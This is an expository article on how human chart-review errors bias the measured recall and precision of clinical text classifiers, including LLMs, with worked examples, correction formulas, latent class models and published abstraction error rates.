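# Evaluating clinical text classifiers against human chart review: label errors, recall and missed cases

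## How human chart review becomes the reference for a classifier

A clinical text classifier is a program that assigns a category to a piece of medical writing, such as a discharge summary or a pathology report. The category is usually a yes or no answer to a question such as whether the patient has diabetes or had a fall. Older classifiers use hand-written rules or statistical models. Many newer ones are large language models (LLMs), general text models that can classify a note from written instructions. Researchers evaluate a classifier by comparing its answers with those of people who read the same records. The human answers are called reference labels, or often the gold standard. They also contain errors, so a classifier's score depends partly on the people who made the labels.

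Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, tested a very simple form of the task. They took 380 notes from two US medical centers and asked 46 LLMs, one condition at a time, whether the patient had each of 29 conditions. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) covers a more specialized use, extracting eight variables from 2,416 free-text reports on stroke and related procedures at three hospitals.

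People want such programs because much of what clinicians know about a patient is recorded only as prose. Hospitals also attach standard diagnosis codes to visits, largely for billing. Researchers can count these codes in seconds, but the codes leave a lot out. *Using large language models to identify prediagnostic clinical features of ovarian cancer* (Funston, Park and colleagues, 2026) covers the year before diagnosis in 136 women with ovarian cancer. Codes showed loss of appetite in 1 of them, while an LLM found it in the free text of 49. For bloating, the numbers were 14 and 70. The free-text figures include the LLM's errors, but those errors can't explain a gap as wide as 1 to 49. *Decoding Complications* (Asperger, Weller and colleagues, 2026) reports 7,546 complications in the free text of the German Stroke Registry for which the registry had no structured field, most often pneumonia,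 urinary tract infection and delirium.

Codes can also record events that did not happen. In *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes* (2025), reviewers read the notes of 400 patients and found 39 with a code for a suicide attempt or self-harm that the notes did not document, and 2 with a documented event but no code. The reviewers read only notes from the 24 hours after the event, so some of the 39 codes may have had support elsewhere.

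### From record to label

Abstraction is the older way to extract information from the prose in medical records. A person called an abstractor reads a record and writes down specified facts under written rules. Zozus, Pieper and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Data Abstracted from Medical Records*, found no authoritative definition of abstraction and wrote their own. Their definition includes copying a value directly, as well as categorizing, interpreting, summarizing and calculating. Two careful readers can disagree on those last four tasks.

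Chart review starts with a manual. *The Adult Changes in Thought (ACT) Medical Records Abstraction Project* (Gatto, Renz and colleagues, 2024) describes one of more than 200 pages, used in a long-running study of dementia in the Seattle area. For each item, the manual gives a definition, the synonyms and abbreviations that clinicians use, and where in the record the information tends to appear. It also has rules for conflicting or missing entries. Abstractors are meant to interpret as little as possible. The Joint Commission, which runs hospital quality measures in the United States, likewise tried in its 2010 manual to define every item "in a manner that obviates the need for interpretation".

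Clinicians find it hard to write down everything they know about reading charts. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, worked with seven cancer research teams on fourteen abstraction tasks, and only two went through without substantial revision. The clinicians knew which notes to trust, how to treat hedged wording and how to put events in order, but they had trouble turning that knowledge into instructions for an LLM. A manual for human abstractors has to contain the same knowledge, so teams tend to write rules by trying them out. The clinicians in *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Symptomatic Adverse Events in Pediatric Oncology* (2025) drafted a guide in joint sessions, labeled 30 notes independently, compared answers and revised the guide before labeling another 70.

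An experienced abstractor then trains new ones by checking their work. In the dementia study, a certified abstractor re-reads every chart that a trainee completes, until three in a row reach at least 93% agreement. After that, a second abstractor re-reads 5% of the finished work. *Field methods in medical record abstraction* (2014) sets the threshold at 95% agreement with the lead abstractor. Agreement of this kind measures consistency within a team. If the lead abstractor misunderstands a rule, everyone who passes the test will misunderstand it the same way, and agreement will stay high.

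Having two people read each record instead of one adds a lot of work. Abstractors in the dementia study spent an average of 13.8 hours per participant, or close to 20,000 hours for the 1,419 people they had finished, and a full second reading would nearly double that. Many projects settle for one reader. In *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* (2026), a single clinician labeled each report because physicians were scarce, and a second reader checked only 10 reports. The two readers agreed on 92.1% of the 443 questions they both answered. They disagreed about whether another 139 questions were relevant, and counting those as disagreements lowers the figure to roughly 70%. In *A domain-specific annotation framework and expert-annotated corpus for structured analysis* (2026), one expert labeled all the German pathology reports, so no agreement figure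 exists.

When two people read the same chart, the project can see where they disagree and has to settle those disagreements through a further reading, called adjudication. Sometimes the same two readers do this together. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) had two certified abstractors answer each question of a heart registry alone and then reconcile their answers. The two agreed on about 98% of questions before reconciling, a figure raised by the many easy questions. Other projects bring in a senior clinician. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records* (2026) had two of four oncologists read each patient's record, blind to each other and to the system under test, and a senior hematologist review their disagreements. The oncologists could also abstain when the documents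 did not clearly support an answer.

It matters whether reviewers label charts before seeing the model's output, because its suggestions can influence their judgment. Asperger and colleagues used two procedures in the same project. For 1,000 registry entries, a neurology resident made labels with an LLM's suggestions in view, and a senior colleague then reviewed them, also with model labels visible. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.3% against the initial labels and 92.4% against the reviewed ones. Part of that rise may reflect genuine corrections, but the scores can't distinguish these from deference to the model. For another 300 entries, two clinicians saved their own answers before seeing the model's, and then reached a consensus.

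Chart review ends with one label per record, which usually doesn't show any doubt the reviewers had. Two nurses labeled each case report for *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* (2026) and discussed their labels until they agreed, but the team did not keep the labels from before the discussion. The paper therefore calls the result a consensus and warns against treating it as objective truth. Other papers often report even less about their labeling. *Natural language processing for geriatric syndromes* (Rahman, Guellil and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies of text processing for conditions such as falls, dementia and delirium. Only 33 reported how many people did the labeling, 18 gave an agreement value, and 7 shared their labeling rules.

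### What a label stands for

Two abstractors who follow their manuals can still label the same patient differently if one manual defines the label by the wording of a note and the other by the whole record. Both labels describe what was documented, which may differ from what happened to the patient.

Mukherjee and colleagues based their labels on the wording of the note, with readers marking whether each condition was present in the narrative. Even this leaves room for inference. The 2008 obesity challenge, a much-used collection of 1,237 discharge summaries, has two sets of labels for the same texts. "Textual" labels cover explicit statements. *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes* (2018) lists their four values as present, absent, questionable and unmentioned. *Keyword-optimized template insertion for clinical note classification via prompt-based learning*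 (2025) describes "intuitive" labels as reflecting a medical expert's reading of the information. These have no "unmentioned" value, because the expert must make a judgment even when the text doesn't mention the condition. If a summary lists insulin among the patient's medicines but never names diabetes, its textual label for diabetes is "unmentioned", while its intuitive label is probably "present". A classifier that returns "yes" for this summary is wrong under the textual scheme and probably right under the intuitive one.

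A label for the whole record draws on far more material than a label for a single note. In *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement* (2026), reviewers at the University of California, Los Angeles, checked charts for 23 conditions, each under its own protocol. They began with pathology, imaging, medications and laboratory results, then read the notes. They marked a chart negative if they did not find enough evidence, so a negative label can mean either that the patient did not have the condition or that the chart contained too little information. In the pilot by Matheson and colleagues, a single question about history or risk factors had an average of 89 candidate sources per patient. A classifier that receives only one note will be counted as missing cases whose evidence is in another document, and a better classifier given the same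 note would miss them too.

The chart itself can also be wrong about the patient. In *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 surgical ward rounds and compared what was said at the bedside with the notes. Of 1,230 points that mattered for care, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly and 4.1% incorrectly, and omitted the other 28.3%. One patient said they still felt nauseous, but the note reads "Denies nausea or vomiting". A classifier that returns "no nausea" for that note has read it correctly, even though the patient was nauseous.

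Notes can also record things that did not happen. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency physicians through 180 encounters. Where an entry could be checked, they could confirm 53.2% of the body systems that physicians had documented as examined. For questions about symptoms, they could confirm 38.5%, but this figure treats the stock phrase "all other systems negative" as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Without it, the share is 54.2%.

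For symptoms, omission from the chart is the larger problem. *Symptom Burden in Long-Term Survivors of Head and Neck Cancer* (2019) compared patients' survey answers with their charts. Pain appeared in the charts of 75% of the patients who reported it. For the other symptoms, the figure was between 4% and 36%. Even at 36%, a classifier that finds 95% of the charted cases finds only about 34% of the patients who have the symptom. Researchers mostly accept this limit because they have nothing better at scale. *Validity of diagnoses, procedures, and laboratory data in Japanese administrative data* (2017) calls chart review the best available reference but notes that it cannot capture what nobody wrote down.

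### The scores

Suppose that a hospital has 10,000 notes and that 200 of them are cases, meaning records that truly have the condition sought. A classifier flags some of the notes. Taking the labels as correct for the moment, every note falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

| | Case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 true positives (TP) | 294 false positives (FP) | 484 |
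| Not flagged | 10 false negatives (FN) | 9,506 true negatives (TN) | 9,516 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The usual measures are ratios of these cells. Medical papers often call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value".

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of records that are cases | (TP + FN) / all | 2% |
| Recall | Share of cases that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% |
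| Specificity | Share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 97% |
| Precision | Share of flagged records that are cases | TP / (TP + FP) | 39% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.56 |
| Accuracy | Share of all records classified correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 97% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here. The classifier labels 97% of the notes correctly, yet three in five of its flags are false alarms, and a program that flagged nothing would score 98%. F1 avoids this problem by leaving out the true negatives. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so it gives a missed case and a false alarm the same weight.

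Precision depends heavily on prevalence. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* (2026), a fairly typical evaluation against manual chart review, tested its methods for finding an inflammatory disease of the esophagus on 100 patients, 36 of whom had the disease. At that prevalence, the classifier in the example would have a precision of about 95% instead of 39%, with the same recall and specificity. Precision measured on a sample with a high proportion of cases is therefore not the precision to expect across all of a hospital's notes.

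Recall on its own is easy to inflate. One very small model in the benchmark by Mukherjee and colleagues had 100% recall and 15.1% precision. The same share of the reference labels across their 380 notes and 29 conditions is "yes", so the model was labeling practically everything "yes".

Agreement between two abstractors needs a different measure, because neither of them is the reference for the other. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014) keeps the two ideas apart by using "validity" for agreement with a gold standard and "reliability" for agreement between raters. The usual measure of reliability is Cohen's kappa, the agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

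kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of records on which the raters agree. The chance term p_e is the product of the two raters' "yes" shares plus the product of their "no" shares. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement is large when a condition is rare. Suppose two abstractors read the 10,000 notes and each marks 200 as cases. If they marked notes at random, they would still agree on 96% of them (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608). If they agree on 98%, kappa is only 0.49. Kappa is this low because 98% agreement leaves 200 disputed notes, so the abstractors share only 100 of the 200 cases that each marked. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) gives a similar example with 60 eyes, in which observed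 agreement stays at 88% but kappa is 0.18 when nearly all the shared verdicts are "yes" and 0.77 when they divide evenly between "yes" and "no". Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence, and raw agreement on a rare condition is even less informative.

Anyone who wants to use the classifier in the example still has to decide how far to trust the labels, which error to avoid first, and whether to report a rate or a count. People decided which 200 notes were cases, and a few wrong decisions among the other 9,800 could change the results. Lowering the threshold for a flag might recover some of the 10 missed cases, but it would also raise the number of false alarms above 294. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to a flagged note and to a missed patient. "Recall 95%" and "10 missed cases in 10,000 notes" describe the same result. In a million notes with the same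 prevalence, the recall would still be 95%, but the missed-case count (the number of cases the classifier fails to flag in a stated set of records) would be 1,000.

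## What label errors do to measured recall and precision

Apparent recall and apparent precision are calculated as if the reference labels were correct. How far they are from the true values depends on which notes the abstractor mislabels. The classifier usually looks worse than it is if its errors are independent of the abstractor's, but it can look much better than it is if the two tend to err on the same notes. Statisticians worked out most of this for comparing a new medical test with an older, imperfect one. The same algebra applies here, with the classifier as the new test and the abstractor as the old one.

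### Independent errors

The calculation uses the prevalence p, the classifier's true recall Se and specificity Sp, and the abstractor's true recall a and specificity b. Independence means that the abstractor's chance of missing a case, or of mislabeling a non-case, is the same whether or not the classifier flagged it.

A note can receive both a flag and a positive label in two ways. Either it is a case and both find it, which happens for a share p·Se·a of all notes, or it is a non-case and both get it wrong, which happens for a share (1−p)(1−Sp)(1−b). The abstractor marks p·a + (1−p)(1−b) of all notes positive. Dividing gives

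apparent recall = [p·Se·a + (1−p)(1−Sp)(1−b)] / [p·a + (1−p)(1−b)]

Precision has the same numerator, but the denominator is the share of notes that the classifier flags:

apparent precision = [p·Se·a + (1−p)(1−Sp)(1−b)] / [p·Se + (1−p)(1−Sp)]

Take the hospital with 10,000 notes and 200 cases, and the classifier with 95% recall and 97% specificity. Suppose, for illustration, that the abstractor finds 90% of the cases and correctly leaves 99% of the non-cases unmarked. The expected counts, rounded, are:

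| | Labeled positive | Labeled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 174 (171 cases, 3 non-cases) | 310 (19 cases, 291 non-cases) | 484 |
| Not flagged | 104 (9 cases, 95 non-cases) | 9,412 (1 case, 9,411 non-cases) | 9,516 |
| Total | 278 (180 cases, 98 non-cases) | 9,722 (20 cases, 9,702 non-cases) | 10,000 |

The abstractor marks 278 notes positive, 98 of them wrongly. The classifier flags 174 of the 278, so its apparent recall is about 63%, although its true recall is 95%. Its apparent misses rise from 10 to about 104, but 95 of those are non-cases that it correctly left unflagged. The abstractor and the classifier both missed one real case, which is counted in the table as a true negative.

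Apparent precision falls much less, from 39% to 36%. The abstractor's two kinds of error affect different scores. An abstractor who missed 10% of the cases but never marked a non-case would leave apparent recall at 95% and lower apparent precision to 35%. One who found every case but wrongly marked 1% of the non-cases would lower apparent recall to 65% and leave apparent precision at about 40%. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, stated the general rule: ignoring the older test's false positives overstates the new test's misses, and ignoring the older test's misses overstates the new test's false positives. Their example was computer diagnosis, which looks worse than it is when a physician's diagnosis is treated as correct.

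A 1% error rate lowers apparent recall this much because cases are rare. Apparent recall is an average of the classifier's flag rates among cases (95%) and non-cases (3%), weighted by the shares of positive labels that are right and wrong. At 2% prevalence, only 180 of the 278 positive labels are right, or 65%. In a sample where 36% of patients are cases, as in the esophagus study described earlier, 98% of the same abstractor's positive labels would be right and apparent recall would be 93%. At 0.2% prevalence, apparent recall would be 17%. Apparent recall depends on prevalence even though true recall doesn't. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) found the same dependence in simulations for every measure tested, including several reputed to be unaffected by prevalence.

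Agreement between abstractors is a poor indicator of the problem. Two abstractors with these error rates, working independently, would agree on 97.7% of the notes. Each marks 2.78% of the notes positive, so chance alone would produce 94.6% agreement, and kappa is (0.977 − 0.946) / (1 − 0.946), or about 0.57. They would both mark 163 notes positive and disagree about 230. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* uses kappa to correct the scores when both the test and the reference depend on an expert's reading. Without the correction, recall and specificity were too low, by amounts that varied with kappa and prevalence.

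### Shared errors

The assumption that a text classifier and an abstractor make independent errors is hard to defend, because both read the same note. If a clinician left the condition out, or recorded it in an abbreviation that nobody outside the ward uses, both are likely to miss it. Any reader would also miss a patient who had nausea but whose chart says "Denies nausea".

Suppose that 20 of the 200 cases are of this kind and that the abstractors and the classifier both miss all of them. The abstractors mark the other 180 and make no further mistakes. The classifier finds 176 of those 180. Its apparent recall is 176/180, or 98%, while its true recall is 176/200, or 88%. The classifier misses 24 cases, but the evaluation shows only 4 of them.

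Precision doesn't change in this example, since all 176 cases the classifier found have positive labels. False positives shared by the abstractor and the classifier inflate measured precision. Suppose the abstractor labels 98 non-cases positive because of an old diagnosis copied from note to note, and the original classifier also flags all 98. If the abstractor also finds every real case, 288 of the 484 flagged notes have positive labels. Measured precision is then 60%, while true precision is 39%.

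Shared errors add to the numerator of apparent recall. Let c be the amount by which the share of cases found by both readers exceeds Se·a. With no false positive labels, apparent recall is Se + c/a. In the example with 20 hidden cases, c is 0.88 − 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.088, so apparent recall is 0.88 + 0.088/0.90, or about 98%. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives expressions for the bias with and without such dependence. False positive labels lower apparent recall while shared errors raise it, so when both are present and the correlation is weak, the score can be too high or too low.

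Foody's simulations show how much apparent recall depends on whether the classifier shares the reference labels' errors. The classifier had a true recall and specificity of 80%, and the reference labels were wrong for 10% of cases and 10% of non-cases. At a prevalence of 10%, apparent recall is 50% if the errors are independent and 94% if the classifier makes every one of the reference's errors too. Foody also tested a classifier no better than chance, with reference labels that were wrong 30% of the time and shared all their errors with it. When half the records are cases, its apparent recall works out at 80%.

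In one real example, the rapid Covid antigen test BinaxNOW was judged against laboratory PCR tests. Both used swabs, usually from the same part of the nose or throat, and a swab that picked up no virus would make both tests negative. The study behind the test's emergency authorization reported that the antigen test missed 15.4% of infections. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, assumed that PCR finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, and calculated that the antigen test missed between 20% and 23.9%.

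### Correction with known abstractor error rates

A project that knows a and b can run the formulas backwards. It can start with the number of cases. If the abstractor marks L of N notes positive, then

number of cases = [L − (1−b)·N] / (a + b − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (278 − 100) / 0.89 = 200, which is correct. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives an equivalent formula. Dividing the result by N gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator of prevalence, which epidemiologists have used since 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this estimator to LLMs that grade other models' answers.

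Recall needs one more count, the number of notes with both a flag and a positive label:

corrected recall = [both − (1−b)·flagged] / [L − (1−b)·N]

In the example, the correction gives (173.9 − 4.8) / (278 − 100) = 95%. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (2021), Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues tested this correction, which they credit to Staquet and colleagues, on simulated data. It recovered the true values when errors were independent, whether the reference was better or worse than the new test.

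The abstractor's recall, a, cancels out of this formula, so the answer depends on b alone. At low prevalence, corrected recall is extremely sensitive to b. If b is really 99% but the project assumes 99.5%, corrected recall comes out at 75%. If the project assumes 98.5%, it comes out at 130%. Hardly any project could measure b precisely enough to rule out these values. Finding 10 wrong labels among 1,000 known non-cases is compatible with a specificity from about 98.2% to 99.5%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also got impossible results when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%, and at 1% prevalence their average "corrected" recall was in the trillions.

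Precision is much easier to correct than recall. Subtracting 1 − b from apparent precision and dividing by a + b − 1 gives 39.3%, and raising b from 98.5% to 99.5% changes the result only from 38.9% to 39.6%. Cases are common among flagged notes, so false positives are a small fraction of the labels there. They are a third of all positive labels, which makes recall harder to correct.

A weak reference also magnifies mistakes in the assumed error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that these mistakes grow in proportion to 1/J, where J is the term a + b − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect reader and 0 for one who guesses. The abstractor in the example has a J of 0.89, so almost all the instability there comes from the rarity of cases.

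Even exact knowledge of a and b doesn't help when the classifier and the reviewers share errors. In the example with 20 hidden cases, a is 90% and b is 100%. Because b is 100%, the correction subtracts nothing and leaves recall at 98%, although true recall is 88%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that both correction methods they compared failed unless the dependence between errors was close to zero. The choice of method also matters. In their reanalysis of a study that compared cell samples with biopsies, uncorrected recall was 65%. One correction raised it to 89%, the other lowered it to 50%, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Their simulations support the higher figure, provided the errors are independent.

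When error rates are uncertain, scores can be recalculated for many plausible values. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of stroke detection on head scans, did this over a grid of values for the radiologists' recall and specificity. It then drew 50,000 more pairs at random, discarded those that implied a negative number of patients, and reported how many remained. This shows how much the result depends on a and b, but the calculation still assumes independence.

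Obradović's method drops that assumption and gives a range instead of a single value. For each combination of flag and label, it calculates how many of the notes could be cases, given a and b. For the counts in the table above, with a and b known exactly, true recall could be anywhere from 38% to 97%. The range narrows if one also assumes what Obradović calls a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the abstractor errs, the classifier is more likely than not to make the same error. Assuming this for missed cases lowers the upper limit to 92%. But errors in this example are independent and true recall is 95%, so the extra assumption is false here and excludes the right answer. The counts can't confirm the assumption, so evaluators have to justify it from what they know about the notes.

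### Latent class models

The abstractor's error rates are often unknown. Researchers can try to estimate them together with the classifier's by fitting a latent class model, which treats the true answer for each note as an unobserved variable. The estimates are the prevalence and error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement and disagreement.

Two readers' labels on one set of notes provide too little information to estimate both readers' recall and specificity. Each note falls into one of four cells, and since the four shares add up to 1, only three are free. The model has five unknowns: the prevalence, plus recall and specificity for each reader. The table above fits a hospital with 200 cases, an imperfect abstractor and a classifier with 95% recall as well as it fits one with 278 cases, a perfect abstractor and a classifier with 63% recall. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of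 real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* had this problem with two laboratory tests on 93 wound samples. The estimates changed with the starting values of the computation, and the paper interprets only a model with a third test added.

Hui and Walter's method needs only two tests. It applies them in two populations with different prevalences and assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. The second population adds three observed frequencies but only one unknown, its prevalence.

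| Readers | Populations | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The six equations in six unknowns have two solutions, because swapping "case" and "non-case" throughout fits the data equally well. Hui and Walter keep the solution in which the standard test is better than chance.

Hui and Walter's example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in two populations. Their model estimated a prevalence of 2.7% among 555 people from a school district and 71.7% among 1,322 people from a sanatorium. It estimated the tests' miss rates at 3.4% and 3.1%, respectively. The study that supplied the sanatorium data had also reported similar miss rates, 3.0% and 3.3%, for 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by culture. This comparison checks only the miss rates, and it isn't independent, because the same study supplied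 most of the model's data. The two tests are also an odd choice for a method that assumes independent errors, because both depend on the body's reaction to tuberculin. Hui and Walter give an X-ray and a blood test as a pair for which independence is reasonable.

For chart review, the two populations might be a general ward and a specialist clinic. Specialists probably document the conditions they treat more explicitly, so both the abstractor and the classifier would make fewer mistakes on the clinic's notes, and the assumption of equal error rates across the two populations would fail. The independence assumption is still weak, because the abstractor and the classifier work from the same text.

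Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a version for several observers and for questions with more than two answers, motivated by patient records. Each observer has a separate set of error rates. The EM algorithm uses the current error rates to calculate how likely each record is to be a case, then uses those probabilities to update the error rates and the prevalence, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. According to the manual for the statistical software Stan, the model extends easily to data where some observers skipped some items.

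The model handles disagreement very differently from a majority vote. With two abstractors like the one in the example, a note that both mark positive has a 99% chance of being a case. A disputed note has only a 16% chance, because at 2% prevalence most disputes come from one abstractor wrongly marking a non-case as positive. If the classifier also flagged the disputed note, the chance rises to 85%.

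That 85% is right only if the three readers err independently. If the classifier flags a note because of the same copied diagnosis that misled the abstractor, its agreement adds very little evidence. Shared misses are worse, because when every reader overlooks the same 20 cases, the latent class model counts them as non-cases. The model doesn't treat any one reader as the correct standard, but it can't detect errors that all of them make.

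Statisticians have built models that allow for dependence between raters. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated studies with four or five tests, some of them correlated. Models that included the right correlations did substantially better than models that assumed independence, though their performance varied. When the analyst didn't know which tests were correlated and allowed for correlation between every pair, results were reasonable if the dependence was confined to people with the disease. With more complex dependence, the model often failed to converge. Okkaoglu and colleagues also note, citing earlier work, that the usual measures of fit are a poor guide to which tests are correlated. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends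 choosing the correlations to include in advance, based on how the tests work. In chart review, two abstractors trained from the same manual are an obvious pair to treat as dependent.

### Repeated answers from one LLM

An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so a researcher might ask it ten times and treat the answers as ten raters. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with seven openly available models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The task was to decide whether an answer to a reasoning problem matched a reference answer, and people had labeled the same items. They used three prompts and two sets of problems, which gave 42 combinations of model, prompt and problem set.

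The ten answers to each item were strongly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same item, N answers carry as much information as N / (1 + (N−1)ρ) independent ones. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten answers carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Collecting more answers per item would add little information, because the equivalent number of independent answers can never exceed 1/ρ.

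The standard latent class model treats the number of "yes" answers per item as a binomial count, which requires the answers to be independent. Most items in the data had nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no" answers. A binomial model fits that pattern with error rates close to zero, but the LLM was often repeating the same mistake. The model underestimated the LLM's total error rate in all 42 combinations. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate (the share of true negatives that the LLM marks positive) never contained the value computed from the human labels.

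Zhang and Martinez replaced the binomial with a beta-binomial distribution. Each item gets its own probability of a "yes", drawn from a beta distribution whose average depends on whether the item is truly positive, and one extra parameter measures the correlation. Estimating that parameter raises the number of answers needed per item from three to five. On the balanced set, the new intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human-label value 90% of the time, but they were about twelve times as wide as the binomial ones. Their average width was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they narrow down the rate very little.

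The model also performs poorly when correlation is very high. In simulations with ρ at 0.90 and ten answers per item, it underestimated a total error rate of 0.25 by 0.19, almost as much as the binomial model did. An LLM that always returns the same answer provides only one observation per item, however often it is asked, and no model can estimate an error rate from those answers. Human labels for 10% of the items cut the average error in estimated prevalence from 0.12 to 0.03 in the combinations where the LLM was better than chance. They did not improve the classification of individual items. A hospital that wants to count cases therefore gains more from a few human labels than from many repeated answers, provided the labels are correct.

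### Methods that take the labels as correct

Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning both combine a classifier's output on every record with human labels on a small sample. They correct the classifier's errors but assume the human labels have none.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists chart review as one source of such labels. To estimate prevalence, the method takes the classifier's average prediction on the unlabeled notes and adds the average difference between label and prediction on the labeled ones. In the example, the classifier flags 4.84% of the notes. If the hospital reviewed a random sample with perfect labels, 2% of the sample would be cases, the average difference would be −2.84 percentage points, and the estimate would be 2%. With the imperfect abstractor, 2.78% of the sample would have positive labels,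 and the estimate would be 2.78%. The method removes the classifier's bias but none of the abstractor's, so a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 2%.

The method also requires that the labeled notes be a random sample of the whole and that the classifier be trained on different data. Even then, the estimate can be less precise than one from the labeled sample alone. In the example, the original version would give a less precise estimate of prevalence even with perfect labels, because the classifier raises so many false alarms. A later version, PPI++, gives weak predictions less weight, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that it is still less precise than the labels alone if the correlation between predictions and labels is too low. For normally distributed data and n labels, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n−2), which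 is 0.1 for 102 labels.

Design-based supervised learning lets researchers label some documents more often than others, provided that they know each document's chance of selection and that it is never zero. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, designed it for social scientists who use LLM labels in regressions. They replace each document's outcome with

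g + (R/π)·(Y − g)

where g is a prediction based on the LLM's label and other data, Y is the expert's label, R is 1 if an expert labeled the document and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance of selection. On average this equals the expert's label, however bad the prediction is. The correction can matter a great deal. In one simulation, LLM labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a set of texts about misinformation, using the LLM's labels directly put the prevalence off by 9 percentage points, and 100 expert labels removed nearly all of that bias.

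The same formula magnifies the effect of expert labeling errors. If experts label 100 of 10,000 documents at random, each document's chance of being labeled, π, is 0.01, and one wrong label shifts the estimated total by 100 documents. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like any that relies on gold-standard labels, can be sensitive to errors in them.

This problem is severe in evaluations of recall, because they often review every flagged record but only a sample of the rest. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) addresses how many unflagged patients to review and which ones, with chart review as the gold standard. Suppose the hospital reviews all 484 flagged notes and a random 1,000 of the 9,516 unflagged ones. The abstractor would mark about 11 of the 1,000 positive, and about 10 of those labels would be wrong. Each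 sampled note represents 9.5 unflagged notes, so the hospital would estimate 104 missed cases when there are 10. Reading those 11 notes again would remove most of the excess, but re-reading only the notes on which the label and classifier disagree introduces another bias.

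## How often human abstractors make mistakes

The corrections in the last section require the abstractor's recall and specificity, and few projects know either. Most of what researchers know about abstraction errors comes from re-abstraction, which doesn't involve a classifier. A second person reads a chart that someone has already abstracted, and the project counts the differences.

### Errors per field

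*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled error rates from 93 papers on clinical studies and registries. It included papers that let readers work out how many data values were inspected and how many were wrong. The journal version, published in March 2025, has the same figures.

| Method | Pooled error rate | 95% confidence interval | Range, errors per 10,000 fields |
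|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction from records | 6.57% | 5.51% to 7.72% | 70 to 2,784 |
| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% | 0.21% to 1.60% | 2 to 358 |
| Data entry by one person | 0.29% | 0.24% to 0.35% | 4 to 650 |
| Data entry by two people | 0.14% | 0.08% to 0.20% | 4 to 33 |

Abstraction produces more than twenty times as many errors per field as data entry by one person, who types values from a completed form into a database.

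The confidence interval for abstraction describes the average across many projects, so it is a poor guide to the error rate of any one project. Rates in individual projects ranged from 0.7% to 27.8%, and a quarter were 9% or higher. Part of that spread arises because projects count errors differently. Some mark a date as wrong if it is off by a day, while others allow several days, and some leave blank fields out of the total. These choices can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. The meta-analysis's own error counts were also inconsistent. One person took them from the papers and repeated a tenth of them at least a year later, and the two readings were only 85% consistent.

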